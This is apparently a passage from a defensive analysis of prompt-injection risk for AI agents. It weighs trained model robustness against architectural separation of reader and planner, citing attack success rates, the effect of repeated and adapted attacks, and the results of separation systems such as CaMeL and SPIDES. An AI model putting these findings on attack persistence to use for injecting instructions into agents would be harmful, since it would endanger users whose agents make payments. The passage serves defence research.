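The first reason not to rely on the model to resist attacks is that the tests can show little. If an attack fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the standard attacks, so they based their main comparison on older ones. A low success rate for a familiar attack may therefore reflect only that training. Meta SecAlign's 9.0% came from such a fixed attack, and the same kind of model did little to resist the adapted attacks used by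 Nasr and colleagues.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the older Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would have been about 99%, so repeated attacks seem to have kept failing in some of the situations tested. Even so, Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence of this kind "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". The s in the formula should therefore be the success rate of the emails that attackers choose to send after testing many versions, which may be much higher than the benchmark average.

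The argument doesn't depend on any particular rate, because it rests on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. It doesn't imply that training always fails, or that training has no value as one layer among several.

Separation's guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies, and SA-CUA's covers improper actions but not leaked secrets. To test how much of the protection comes from the design rather than the model, Zverev and colleagues let the attacker write a model's output whenever its input contained untrusted text. SPIDES still blocked every attack, while an earlier masking system let through between 4.6% and 6.8%. SOPGuard, which restricts only the movement of data between websites, let through between 53% and 73%. A benchmark with a well-trained model would have hidden much of this difference. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, Ma and colleagues found that the standard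 attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence tested on that model would look excellent.

For low-stakes, reversible work, a resistant model is probably enough, and separation would lose more tasks than it saved. Payments are different because one successful injection by email can be worth thousands of euros. Better models also reduce the penalty for separation. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 in FIDES is one example, and Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the penalty for their multi-agent version of CaMeL shrink as models improved. A firm that buys a stronger model to resist injections will therefore also lose fewer tasks if it separates the reader from the planner.
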